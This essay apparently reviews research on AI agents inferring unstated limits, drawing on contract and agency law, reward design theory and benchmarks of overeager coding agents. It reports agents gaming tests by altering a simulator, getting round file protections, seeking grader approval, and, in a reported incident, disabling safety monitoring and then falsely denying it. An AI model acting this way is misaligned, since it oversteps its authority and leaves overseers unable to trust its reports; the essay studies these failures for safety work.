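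A long task weakens the guarantee. If the agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q at 0.1, the worst-case multiplier for the whole task is 10^10. To avoid this, the developer has to rank whole plans rather than individual steps, as Carey did, much as the paper agent has to count all its orders against one limit.

### Side effects and intent

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward for changing its surroundings, usually compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The penalty is the size of the change multiplied by a weight, λ. Suppose the box-moving robot earns 1 for each box, and 0.1 more if it knocks over the vase instead of walking around it. If breaking the vase counts as a change of 5, the robot avoids the vase as long as 5λ is more than 0.1, which means λ must be above 0.02. But moving a box is also a change. If it counts as 0.5, the robot moves no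 boxes once λ is above 2, because the penalty for each box is then larger than the reward.

Any λ between 0.02 and 2 works here, but a job that is disruptive in itself, such as demolishing a wall, may leave no suitable value. Liability for harm to others is more selective, since it doesn't normally make people pay for changes that nobody minds. "Doing nothing" can also be a bad comparison, because an agent driving a van shouldn't get credit for letting go of the wheel. A penalty for changing the surroundings also does little to discourage recounting, which barely changes them. OpenAI's Model Spec now addresses side effects in words, which avoids choosing a λ but leaves the model to decide how much they matter.

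Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is closest to how a court looks for intent. The agent assumes that the developer chose the stated score because it produced good behavior in the setting the developer had in mind. It then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

P(intended score | stated score) ∝ P(stated score | intended score, original setting) × P(intended score).

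Suppose the developer wrote "1 point per box" while thinking of a storeroom with 30 boxes. The developer may want as many boxes moved as possible, or may just want the room cleared. Both goals lead to the same behavior in that storeroom, so the robot can't tell from the score which one the developer has, and it should consider both. If the robot gets a chance to buy another 100 boxes, the right action depends on the goal. If buying them has a value of 100 under the first goal and −500 under the second, and the two goals are equally likely, the expected value is −200 and the robot shouldn't buy them.

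This design handles the missing limit better than the other four because the agent considers why the developer left the limit out. Its weakness is that the agent can only choose from a list of possible intentions, so if "clear the room" isn't on the list, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it. Language models may help by suggesting plausible intentions that a developer would never have listed. Liu and colleagues used a less formal version of the same idea when they prompted coding agents to treat instructions as evidence.

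### How much a fixed objective has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that any fixed score will be safe for a very capable agent. A consequentialist objective scores results regardless of how the agent produced them. In the paper's model, a designer has true preferences r* but can give the agent only an approximation, r̂. The agent learns how the world works, then chooses the plan that maximizes r̂.

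They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold V†, set somewhere between the values of two outcomes. In the first, an untrained robot moves at random and probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximizes an arbitrary score, which is much worse because the robot is competent enough that it would rearrange the world to suit that score.

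Their first theorem gives the minimum information that r̂ must contain about r* for the agent to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ ε).

Here I is the information in bits, and ε is roughly the value an agent gets by maximizing an arbitrary score. KL measures the gap between two probabilities and grows as ε approaches zero. Each possible outcome has some probability that a capable agent is able to produce it, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is small, the agent will often be unable to produce the outcome the designer described, so the designer has to describe about 1/p safe alternatives.

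If V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, far less than the data developers already use. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work, including all its future logs and requests, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

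It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes together. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping doesn't help their coding agent, but they reach this by assuming that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. That seems wrong for small tasks. "The office has about ten more boxes of paper and little else has changed" covers a huge number of detailed outcomes, and an agent can nearly always bring about one of them. With p close to 1, the minimum is small. (A small minimum doesn't prove that the agent is safe, only that this argument no longer shows that it isn't.)

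The argument is more worrying for open-ended jobs. In the paper's main example, an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid loses points for power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A developer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

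Even a good guess at an unstated limit doesn't make it safe for an agent to maximize its score. The theorem covers fixed scores, including those with a cap or a penalty for side effects. It also covers an agent that uses inverse reward design once and then maximizes its best estimate of what the developer wanted. The proof begins with scores that are the best possible estimate, given what the designer communicated.

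Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to keep learning what the designer wants while the agent works, from feedback, from questions and from the surroundings. This supports asking the office manager and updating the baseline after each correction. The other is to hold the agent back. Their third theorem considers an agent that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(agent's behavior ‖ base behavior),

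where λ now measures how hard the agent optimizes. However little information r̂ contains, for some r̂ there is a λ at which the agent does better than the base behavior, provided that some of the base policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

Developers often train language models with a similar KL term, which works like a quantilizer with a looser limit, and a much looser one for rare actions. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance under normal behavior, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 takes it with a probability of at most one in 100 million. A policy with the same average divergence from normal behavior could take that action more than one time in ten, because the KL term averages over everything the agent does. The quantilizer's bound is therefore the better choice for a developer worried about rare disasters, although it is harder to apply to a large model.

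The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right λ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point at which more optimization starts to do harm before reaching it, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization itself. Its argument rests on the lack of any proof that the gap between the stated and intended goals is harmless, so it supports caution but doesn't show that harm will occur. A developer could increase λ gradually and watch the results, but this works only if the first signs of trouble are mild and visible.

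### Where an agent could learn its limits

Maier and colleagues also challenge the common assumption that a trained model satisfies its objective. The model may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data cover only some situations, and training stops before it finds the best available model. The gaps in the training data matter most for limits, so the choice of examples is as important as the formula for the objective. Vision models have learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them, and a purchasing agent might similarly learn to keep orders small only when the request mentions a budget.

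Demonstrations are the most obvious source. A developer could train the agent on thousands of orders placed by experienced office managers. As Carey puts it, behavior that the score doesn't encode has to appear in the demonstrations. But good managers rarely come close to ordering too much, so their records show what is normal and give little evidence of where the limit lies.

Human judgments can help settle borderline cases. The developer could show people the instruction "order more paper" with an order for 15 boxes, ask whether a reasonable user would expect it, and reward the agent when they say yes. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out a problem with mixing such judgments into ordinary training. Developers also train agents in sandboxes, isolated test environments where an automated scorer may check only whether the agent completed the task. Such a scorer rewards completion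 even when a person would object. Suppose human judges approve the 15 boxes 20% of the time, but nine-tenths of the agent's practice takes place in sandboxes that always reward the order. The order then earns a reward 92% of the time overall, and the human judgments have little effect. The agent might also learn to tell the two settings apart and show restraint only when it expects a person to judge it.

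In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay argued that AI systems could learn from judges' opinions how to handle directions that leave a great deal unsaid. These opinions apply broad standards, such as loyalty and reasonableness, to particular facts and explain the result. *Orange and Rockland*, for example, includes a disputed quantity, a decision and five factors for reaching it. Court cases also supply examples that demonstrations tend to lack, because people mostly sue over amounts near or beyond the limit. That also makes the cases a biased sample, and a model trained only on lawsuits might treat every large order as an attempt to exploit a price.

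A developer could also remove a term from a real contract and train the model to recover it. This has the advantage of a known answer. The developer can also penalize high and low guesses unequally, as in the newsvendor formula. Suppose the hidden limit is 400 bags of salt, and guessing too high is three times as bad as guessing too low. A guess of 500 then loses 300 points and a guess of 300 loses 100, so a model that is unsure learns to guess low. The drawback is that people tend to write down the terms that the other side would not otherwise assume. A contract's written limits may therefore be a poor sample of the limits that people leave unsaid. (The next section describes how well models recover hidden terms.)

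### When training rewards pleasing the grader

All these methods need a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. An agent can score well by working out either what the user wants or what the grader rewards. If the grader is accurate, both approaches produce the same orders during training. The orders can differ afterwards, when the agent works for a user whose wishes the grader would have misjudged.

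Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, study which of a model's traits spread during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and each update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They aim to find the pressures behind a bad trait so that developers can remove the cause.

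The basic arithmetic is simple. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in the model's output,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

where s scores the trait in each attempt and ω is the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability. Suppose an agent orders too much in 20% of its attempts. An update makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely, perhaps because the grader likes to see a full cupboard. Over-ordering then rises to 24%, even if nothing in the scoring rules mentions it.

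Soubki and colleagues produced this effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. After just 100 updates with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following hints made sense for a model that was bad at arithmetic, since guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time. A larger model that could do the sums would gain less from doing so. But estimating what an unknown user wants is hard for any model, so an agent might learn to rely on the grader's habits in much the same way.

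Developers can try to predict such changes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning helped predict its later behavior, but that some traits became much more or less common during training. Predictions improved when they combined how common a behavior was at the start with how much better it scored than the alternatives. In the report's formula, each batch of attempts strengthens a behavior in proportion to both. Before training, a developer could therefore measure how often an agent over-orders, check whether over-ordering tends to score higher, and correct the grader if it does.

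Seeking the grader's approval is harder to measure than over-ordering, because an agent can do it without changing its orders. It also has an advantage over a narrow habit like "order about ten boxes," which helps only with paper, because it works on every task with a grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model and finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it is very rare at the start. The framework from van der Weij and colleagues makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing. The obvious way to teach an agent to infer limits in general is to train it on paper, salt, web searches and many other tasks, but that variety may also favor reward-seeking.

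Evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find this effect in a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That test was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

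The developer could run the same test on a purchasing agent by teaching one copy that its grader prefers large orders and another that its grader prefers small ones, then giving both the same purchase records and request for paper. If the two copies order different amounts, the agent is following the grader rather than the office manager.

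## Testing whether models infer unstated limits

To keep within an unstated limit, an agent has to work out the limit and then act on it, which are separate abilities. An agent might correctly say that an office manager who asks for more paper wants about 10 boxes, then order 40 because its training rewarded a full cupboard. The search agents that called a broken tool's results useless but kept querying it had a similar problem. Researchers have mostly tested the two abilities separately, using contracts for the first and coding tasks for the second.

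### Recovering a hidden contract term

Researchers know what a hidden contract term says, so they can use it to test the first ability as well as to train it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman removed an agreed clause from a contract, invented a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers how the dispute should be resolved. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

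The first experiment used three contracts. In one, a talent agency arranged a performance by a rapper, and the hidden clause let the agency keep its commission if the show didn't happen, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. In another, an injured worker hired a law firm and accepted a $60,000 settlement the next day without telling the firm. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage. The third was a requirements contract for plastic bottles. All three came from court files behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

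| Readers | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 465 | 55% |
| Law students | 77 | slightly above 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 48 | about 59% |
| Language models | 6, with 20 runs each | 88% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right every time, and the weakest, GLM 5.1, was right 70% of the time. Three disputes are too few to show much about contracts in general, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. The same six models recovered the hidden term 87% of the time. For two of the models, 112 of these contracts were too recent to be in the training data, and both did as well on those as overall, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

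### Usual and unusual terms

The models did much better on ordinary terms than on unusual ones. Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the 119 hidden clauses by whether they matched the normal term in the market or the law's default rule. The six models were right 93.6% of the time when a clause matched and 59.8% of the time when it didn't. Arbel and Hoffman call this split suggestive, since even experts might sort some clauses differently.

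These percentages imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual. A program that always gave the normal term, without reading the contract, would get the other 97 right and score 82%, only slightly below the models' 87%. But it would score close to zero on the unusual clauses, so the models were clearly using information from the rest of the contract.

All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each of the five the hidden clause reversed a convention. For example, one clause let a license holder transfer its rights to anyone without asking the owner. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer, so a user can't be sure an answer is right just because several models agree on it.

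Arbel and Hoffman ran two more tests to find out where the correct answers came from. They first rewrote the three original contracts to favor the other side and asked the same questions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% because the models changed their predictions less than the new wording called for. They then gave the models only the contracts' titles. Accuracy was still 68%, 43 points better than guessing, compared with 63 points better when the models could read the original contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular text.

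The results behind that average differed widely by contract. Withholding the text didn't reduce accuracy on the law firm's contract or the bottle contract, but it reduced accuracy almost to chance on the rapper's contract.

Models can also work out the answer from the description of a dispute. In a test with yes-or-no questions, they chose the right winner 76% of the time from the description alone and 82% of the time with the contract. On disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without the contract, including it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is a big improvement but still no better than chance.

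The same pattern would be easy to miss in a purchasing agent, because an agent that knows what offices usually order will satisfy most managers even if it never opens the purchase records. The manager who needs 40 boxes for a mailing is like the license owner with the unusual clause, and the agent has to read the records to serve that manager.

### Getting the number wrong

The bottle contract is the closest of these examples to the court cases on open quantities. Milo's Tea Company had agreed to buy all it required of certain types of container from the manufacturer CKS. In the invented dispute, Milo's told CKS that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS made the bottles and stored them for several months, and then Milo's refused to take them. The hidden clause allowed CKS to charge for stock it held because of a purchase order or a forecast, so Milo's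 had to pay.

The models chose this answer in 84 of 120 runs (70%). They did better than the lawyers but only about as well as the law students and the public. Most of the lawyers who answered incorrectly said Milo's would owe money only for signed purchase orders. This contract didn't work that way, but the guess was sensible because many supply contracts do.

A second question asked what price CKS could charge. Under the hidden clause, CKS could choose between the current market price, $8,950, and the cost of materials plus storage, $6,400. In the 84 runs where the model answered the main question correctly, it never chose this answer. In 81 of them, it chose the contract price of $8,516 alone, and in the other three it chose an option that combined the contract and market prices. People did far better. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the models gave too much weight to the price list in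 the contract's first section.

The models correctly inferred that Milo's owed something, but not how much, and they seem to have wrongly relied on a prominent number nearby. An agent inferring an unstated quantity could make the same mistake with a credit limit or the size of last month's order.

The experiment was also easier than an agent's job in one respect, because the questions told the models that a clause was missing and offered four possible answers. An agent told to "order more paper" gets no such warning, and research on clarifying questions has found that agents often fail to notice a gap. Arbel and Hoffman also aren't sure whether unwritten terms are harder to recover than written ones. Unwritten terms may be easier because people leave out what is obvious, or harder because models have seen many examples of written terms and the gaps that reach a court may involve events nobody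 foresaw.

### Coding agents without a stated scope

Tests of the second ability examine what agents do. In "Overeager Coding Agents", Qu and colleagues built 500 harmless coding tasks and used them to test various combinations of four agent products and six models in about 7,500 runs. Each task included "traps", actions outside what the user had authorized. A program checked the record of each run and counted the agent as overeager if it had taken at least one of these actions.

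A task is useful for this purpose only if careful and careless agents behave differently on it. The researchers ran a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive scripted agent through each candidate task. They kept a task only if the aggressive agent set off every trap that the cautious one did and at least one more. They also checked that an agent could finish the task without setting off any traps.

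The most informative experiment used 76 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were identical, except that only one had a section stating the scope of the user's consent. The experiment tested Anthropic's agent product, Claude Code, running three different models.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager with scope stated | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
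| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6 never overstepped its scope when the scope was written down, but it did on 13 of the 76 tasks when it had to infer the scope. So a benchmark that lists the limits in its prompts mainly tests whether an agent can follow written limits, and may provide little evidence of whether it can infer unstated ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose these 76 tasks by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In the larger benchmark, where the wording, files and other details also varied, removing the scope statement raised GLM-4.6's rate of overeager behavior by only 2.6 percentage points. Results on the 76 tasks also varied between rounds of runs. Without the scope statement, MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager on 21.1% of tasks in one round and 6.6% in another.

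The agent's framework, meaning the software that gives the model its tools and decides when it needs permission, mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager on 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. Across the three models tested in every framework, the rate was 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, 5.4–13.5% in Codex CLI, 10.0–13.1% in Gemini CLI, and 11.8–27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its caution didn't seem to make it less useful, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

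*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives some reason to doubt that asking first solves much of the problem. It tested the same four frameworks with five models, running each combination 500 times, and found that agents were overeager in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. This time OpenHands was the worst framework, averaging 36.16%, while the other three averaged between 11.20% and 16.08%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands rose from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8% in the second.

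Much of the difference probably comes from how the second study worked. Its software shifted runs toward the kinds of task that most often made each agent overeager, and added pressure to the prompts and files. Its figures therefore show how often the researchers could provoke overeager behavior, not how often users would see it. The scoring was also stricter, because a run counted as overeager if the agent added or deleted any file without being asked, even if the user would have been happy with the change. A framework that tends to leave extra files behind would score badly under this rule.

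Neither study compared the same framework with and without asking, so neither shows how much asking helps. Both support the more modest conclusion that a model's test results in one framework are a poor guide to its behavior in another. In SNARE, the framework explained 56% of the variation in overeager behavior, the model explained 21%, and the particular combination of the two explained the remaining 23%.

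### What a reasonable user would expect

A trap applies a fixed rule, but whether an action goes too far often depends on what the person wanted. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead defines overeager actions as surprising and sometimes reckless ones that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Agency law applies a similar standard to a human agent's reading of an instruction.

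Their method also deals with the risk that a capable model will recognize an artificial test and behave better than usual. The researchers took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each off partway. A second model then played the user for up to three more exchanges and steered the conversation toward a situation that might lead the agent to do too much. With three agents and three situations, this produced 900 audits.

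The continuations were fairly convincing. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judging model picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, about as often as the original sessions they came from (43%). It picked scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. Agents voiced suspicion that they were being tested in only five of the 900 audits.

About seven in ten audits scored 1, the least concerning score on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores were 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3. But the results varied widely by situation, and the behavior the researchers were looking for appeared in 1–6% of audits in one situation and 87–94% in another.

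The third situation is the most relevant to scope. The simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change, so the agent had no reason to edit anything. GPT-5.6 Terra still made changes in 6 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one case, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had handled errors a particular way, and it edited three files in response.

These counts may be too high by the researchers' own standard. A person who checked ten of the audits disagreed with the judging model's verdict on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person didn't think mattered. Lim and Neo kept the stricter count because their instructions to the judge covered any edit. But the person's reading seems at least as good for deciding what a reasonable user would mind. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers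 estimate that this person would have confirmed only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts.

The researchers also compared stated and unstated limits. In one situation, the agent had to change a file that was protected against editing. Nearly all the agents got around the protection, perhaps because they took it for a fault. When the project's instructions said that agents must not change protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing this completely, so their problem was apparently in working out the limit. Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 audits, even with the limit in writing.

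### Keeping an amount near a target

Almost all of these tests concern forbidden actions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) comes closer to testing amounts, using simulations in which models must keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps and are penalized for having too much or too little. The study ran each simulation ten times on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now several generations old.

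In the simplest version, the model chooses how much to consume at each step, and its level rises by that amount. The level also changes at random by between −5 and +3, so it falls by 1 per step on average and the model has to consume about 1 per step to compensate. The model earns 1 point for each unit it consumes. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, it loses 10 points for every unit of the distance. With H as the level, H* as the target and a as the amount consumed, the score for a step is

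a − 10 × |H − H*| if |H − H*| > 10, and a otherwise.

The formula adds up rewards that the model saw separately. Consuming more earns a small reward, but a model whose level rises far above the target loses much more than it gains.

Both models mostly succeeded at this. They did much worse with two independent quantities, each with its own target, and tended to push one far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for a few steps and then began consuming more and more of the second resource, which had a target of 100 units. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, which earned it 325 points, while the penalty for being 10,984 units over the target was nearly 110,000. It finished 10,978 units over.

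The models saw their rewards and penalties after every step, so they didn't have to infer anything here. They also hadn't run out of memory, since the full history was in the prompt and took up only a small part of the available space. One of the researchers' explanations is that a model starts to copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. That would resemble the purchasing agent that uses its own past orders as the baseline.

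It is hard to say how common these failures are because the paper shows selected runs and gives no overall scores. In some runs, the models succeeded to the end. In a related test, the models had to divide their effort between two totals, with diminishing returns from each. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a hint that balance was beneficial led to much better results, though some failures remained. Current models may handle all these simulations easily, but the design is still useful because it penalizes doing too little as well as too much and lasts long enough to reveal slow drift.

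### When an agent finds permission that nobody gave

Outside the lab, it can be hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood a limit or ignored it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two of its agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One of the instructions was about sending messages during an unrelated search. The other agent later falsely told its user that it had not changed the monitoring.

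The agents had considered the safeguards, so they hadn't simply overlooked them. They might have honestly misread how far their instructions went, or they might have been looking for an excuse. OpenAI said the behavior could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Developers' written rules already tell agents to stay within an agreed scope, but such a rule doesn't help if an agent has convinced itself that the scope is wider than it is.

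When an agent exceeds an unstated limit, a developer could investigate why by giving the same model the instruction in a separate session and asking whether a reasonable user would expect the action. If the answer is yes, the model has probably misjudged the limit. If the answer is no, the problem is in applying the limit during the task. The sessions have to be separate because the question could remind the agent to be careful. The answer isn't conclusive, since the model may tailor it to please a grader.

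### Designing a better test

None of these studies tests everything an agent needs to choose a sensible amount, but their methods would work well together. To test the agent that orders paper, a developer could write test cases that each include purchase records, a calendar, the request for more paper, and the amount the manager really wanted, which the agent would not see.

The developer could then run four versions of each case. The first states the limit in the request and the second leaves it out, so comparing the agent's results shows how well it infers the limit. The third changes the records to support a different amount. If the agent still orders the same number, it isn't using the records. The fourth removes the records to show what the agent would guess from general knowledge. Qu and colleagues compared requests with and without a stated limit, and Arbel and Hoffman ran tests similar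 to the third and fourth.

The hidden numbers could come from past orders, but those show what managers bought, which may not be what they wanted. Alternatively, volunteers could write down their limit privately, then write the instruction as they normally would. This would measure limits that people really leave unsaid, but thinking about the limit first may lead people to write clearer instructions than usual.

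The cases should also include unusual users, with some evidence of what makes them unusual. Suppose that out of 100 managers, 80 want the usual 10 boxes, 10 want 40 because they have a mailing on the calendar, and 10 want 2 because they are about to move offices. As in the earlier example, each extra box costs $3 and each missing box costs $1. Four simple agents would get these results.

| Agent | Orders too much | Orders the right amount | Average cost |
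|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders nothing | 0% | 0% | $12.20 |
| Always orders 10 | 10% | 80% | $5.40 |
| Orders 10, but spots half of the unusual cases | 5% | 90% | $2.70 |
| Always orders 40 | 90% | 10% | $83.40 |

A test that counted only excessive orders would give the top rank to the agent that orders nothing. If every manager in the test wanted 10 boxes, the agent that always orders 10 would get a perfect score without reading any records. To favor the third agent, the test must include managers who want unusual quantities and penalize ordering too little.

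Qu and colleagues partly address the first problem by reporting how many tasks the agents completed. That detects an agent that refuses to do anything, but a yes-or-no measure of completion is less suited to open-ended tasks. An agent that collects three sources for a user who wanted thirty has completed the task in some sense, so the developer has to score the size of the shortfall.

Some of the unusual managers should leave no evidence of how many boxes they want. No agent could work out that these managers want 40, so to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the developer should give credit for asking, or for placing a small order and reporting the assumption behind it.

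Finally, the test should span many orders, because the runaway consumption in *BioBlue* often began only after a period of good behavior. The developer could ask the agent to keep the cupboard stocked for a simulated year and check the total as well as each order. Repeating the whole test several times would also help, because the results for MiniMax-M2.7 changed a lot between rounds on the same 76 tasks.

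## Where the comparison with contract law fails

An agent that does well on such tests is still in a very different position from a company with a contract. Buyers and sellers have opposing interests, while an agent should be on the user's side, and this difference is the reason for turning to agency law. Seven other differences affect how much of the legal doctrine an agent can use.

### Judging in advance

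A court deciding whether an order was too large has heard both sides argue, and it knows how prices moved and what the buyer did with the goods. An agent ordering paper has nobody arguing for a smaller order, and it has to choose a quantity before it can know what prices will do or how the paper will be used.

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) uses this difference in timing to distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a list of chemicals that factories may not release, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides which substances count. Section 2-306 is mostly a standard, since it doesn't specify how large an "unreasonably disproportionate" quantity is.

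But the companies in these cases also had to guess in advance, as Hess did when the utility asked for more oil. An agent is in the same position as Hess, and it can use past decisions to predict how its choice will be judged. Kaplow points out that a standard works almost like a rule if everyone knows what evidence the court will rely on. An agent that knows its user will compare the order with last year's purchases already has most of the guidance it needs.

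Wrong guesses matter less when correcting them costs little. An office that receives 10 boxes of paper instead of 7 can use the extra three next month. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a regulator that can set the required level of care before people act (a rule) or afterward (a standard). Waiting lets the regulator learn from what people do, but anyone who misjudged the requirement then has to pay to adjust, so standards are more attractive when adjusting costs little.

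### Harm that money cannot repair

If Hess had guessed wrong, it could have paid the utility the extra cost of buying oil elsewhere. Damages are an adequate remedy for most broken sales contracts because the buyer can get the same goods from another seller, but money can't restore a deleted password file if there was no other copy.

Courts sometimes prevent such harm instead of leaving it to damages. When Detroit Diesel warned of mass layoffs, the judge ordered its supplier to keep shipping parts. An agent can also treat irreversible steps differently, and the newsvendor formula does this by assigning a large penalty to going too far. However, the formula depends on accurate probabilities. An agent that is 99% sure the user wants a file deleted, but is right only 95% of the time in such cases, will make five times as many mistakes as it expects. A fixed rule to ask before deleting anything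 without a backup is safer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that published incidents have made unauthorized, irreversible actions by AI agents a foreseeable harm. It also argues that a responsible director could not deploy such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. Revoking an agent's authority can prevent further deletions but doesn't restore files the agent has already deleted.

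### Who pays

The threat of liability helps keep human agents within their authority. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that they can face financial and even criminal penalties, and that software cannot.

The developer or user can still pay and can also change the system. Like an AI agent, a corporation doesn't fear fines, but its managers do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may show how far the law will go. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

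Liability works less well for small mistakes. If an agent orders three unwanted boxes of paper for each of a million users, at $3 a box, the total loss is $9 million. But no user is likely to sue over $9, so the developer may have to worry more about losing customers than about being sued.

Blycha and colleagues suggest that blocking an agent's unlawful actions can give it something like a driver's experience of speeding fines. This seems doubtful unless somebody also trains the model on the results. The agent may react to a block within the same session, but the block doesn't change the underlying model.

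### Tasks without a history

Gulf and Eastern had 30 years of fuel orders to consult, but an agent organizing an office's first conference has no earlier order of name badges. Past orders can also stop being useful. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent sent to buy eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu has to weigh a much higher price against going without a staple food.

A hypothetical agreement could substitute for a baseline. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI system could follow norms that people would have agreed on if they had negotiated. They think incomplete contracts will generally require this approach, which also avoids the burden of real negotiations. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximations for systems with limited time or computing power.

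This approach works better for prohibitions than for amounts. Most people would agree that an agent buying name badges shouldn't sign a three-year supply contract. But to work out how many badges the user would have agreed to, the agent has to know what an extra one is worth to them. Courts face the same problem when a contract has no quantity term, though the agent can at least ask how many guests are coming.

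### People outside the agreement

Section 2-306 settles what is fair between a buyer and a seller. Suppose 300 stores each send an agent to buy road salt before a storm, and each agent sensibly orders 350 bags. Together they buy 105,000 bags, and a hospital that needs salt for its parking lot may find none left, although no agent exceeded its instructions.

The law has never relied on contract doctrine alone to protect people outside a contract. In the Standard Oil case, for example, antitrust law protected competitors. An AI agent can similarly follow separate rules that protect other people. Tan and colleagues want an assistant to serve its user within limits that prevent harm to others, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

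Such rules are harder to write for harm that many agents cause together. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that contracts between companies may not cover this harm, which leaves people outside those contracts to rely on general law such as negligence. They call the interaction between the contracts and general law the most significant legal question their proposal leaves open. For the salt, a limit on bags per customer would probably work better than any rule built into the agents.

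### One reading applied everywhere

Companies can use vague terms partly because most contracts never reach a court. A precise limit becomes more worthwhile when an agent applies the same term millions of times. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to interpret and apply. Suppose a precise limit costs $200,000 to work out and saves 50 cents on each decision. It pays for itself after 400,000 decisions, which two companies with monthly orders will never reach but a popular agent easily could.

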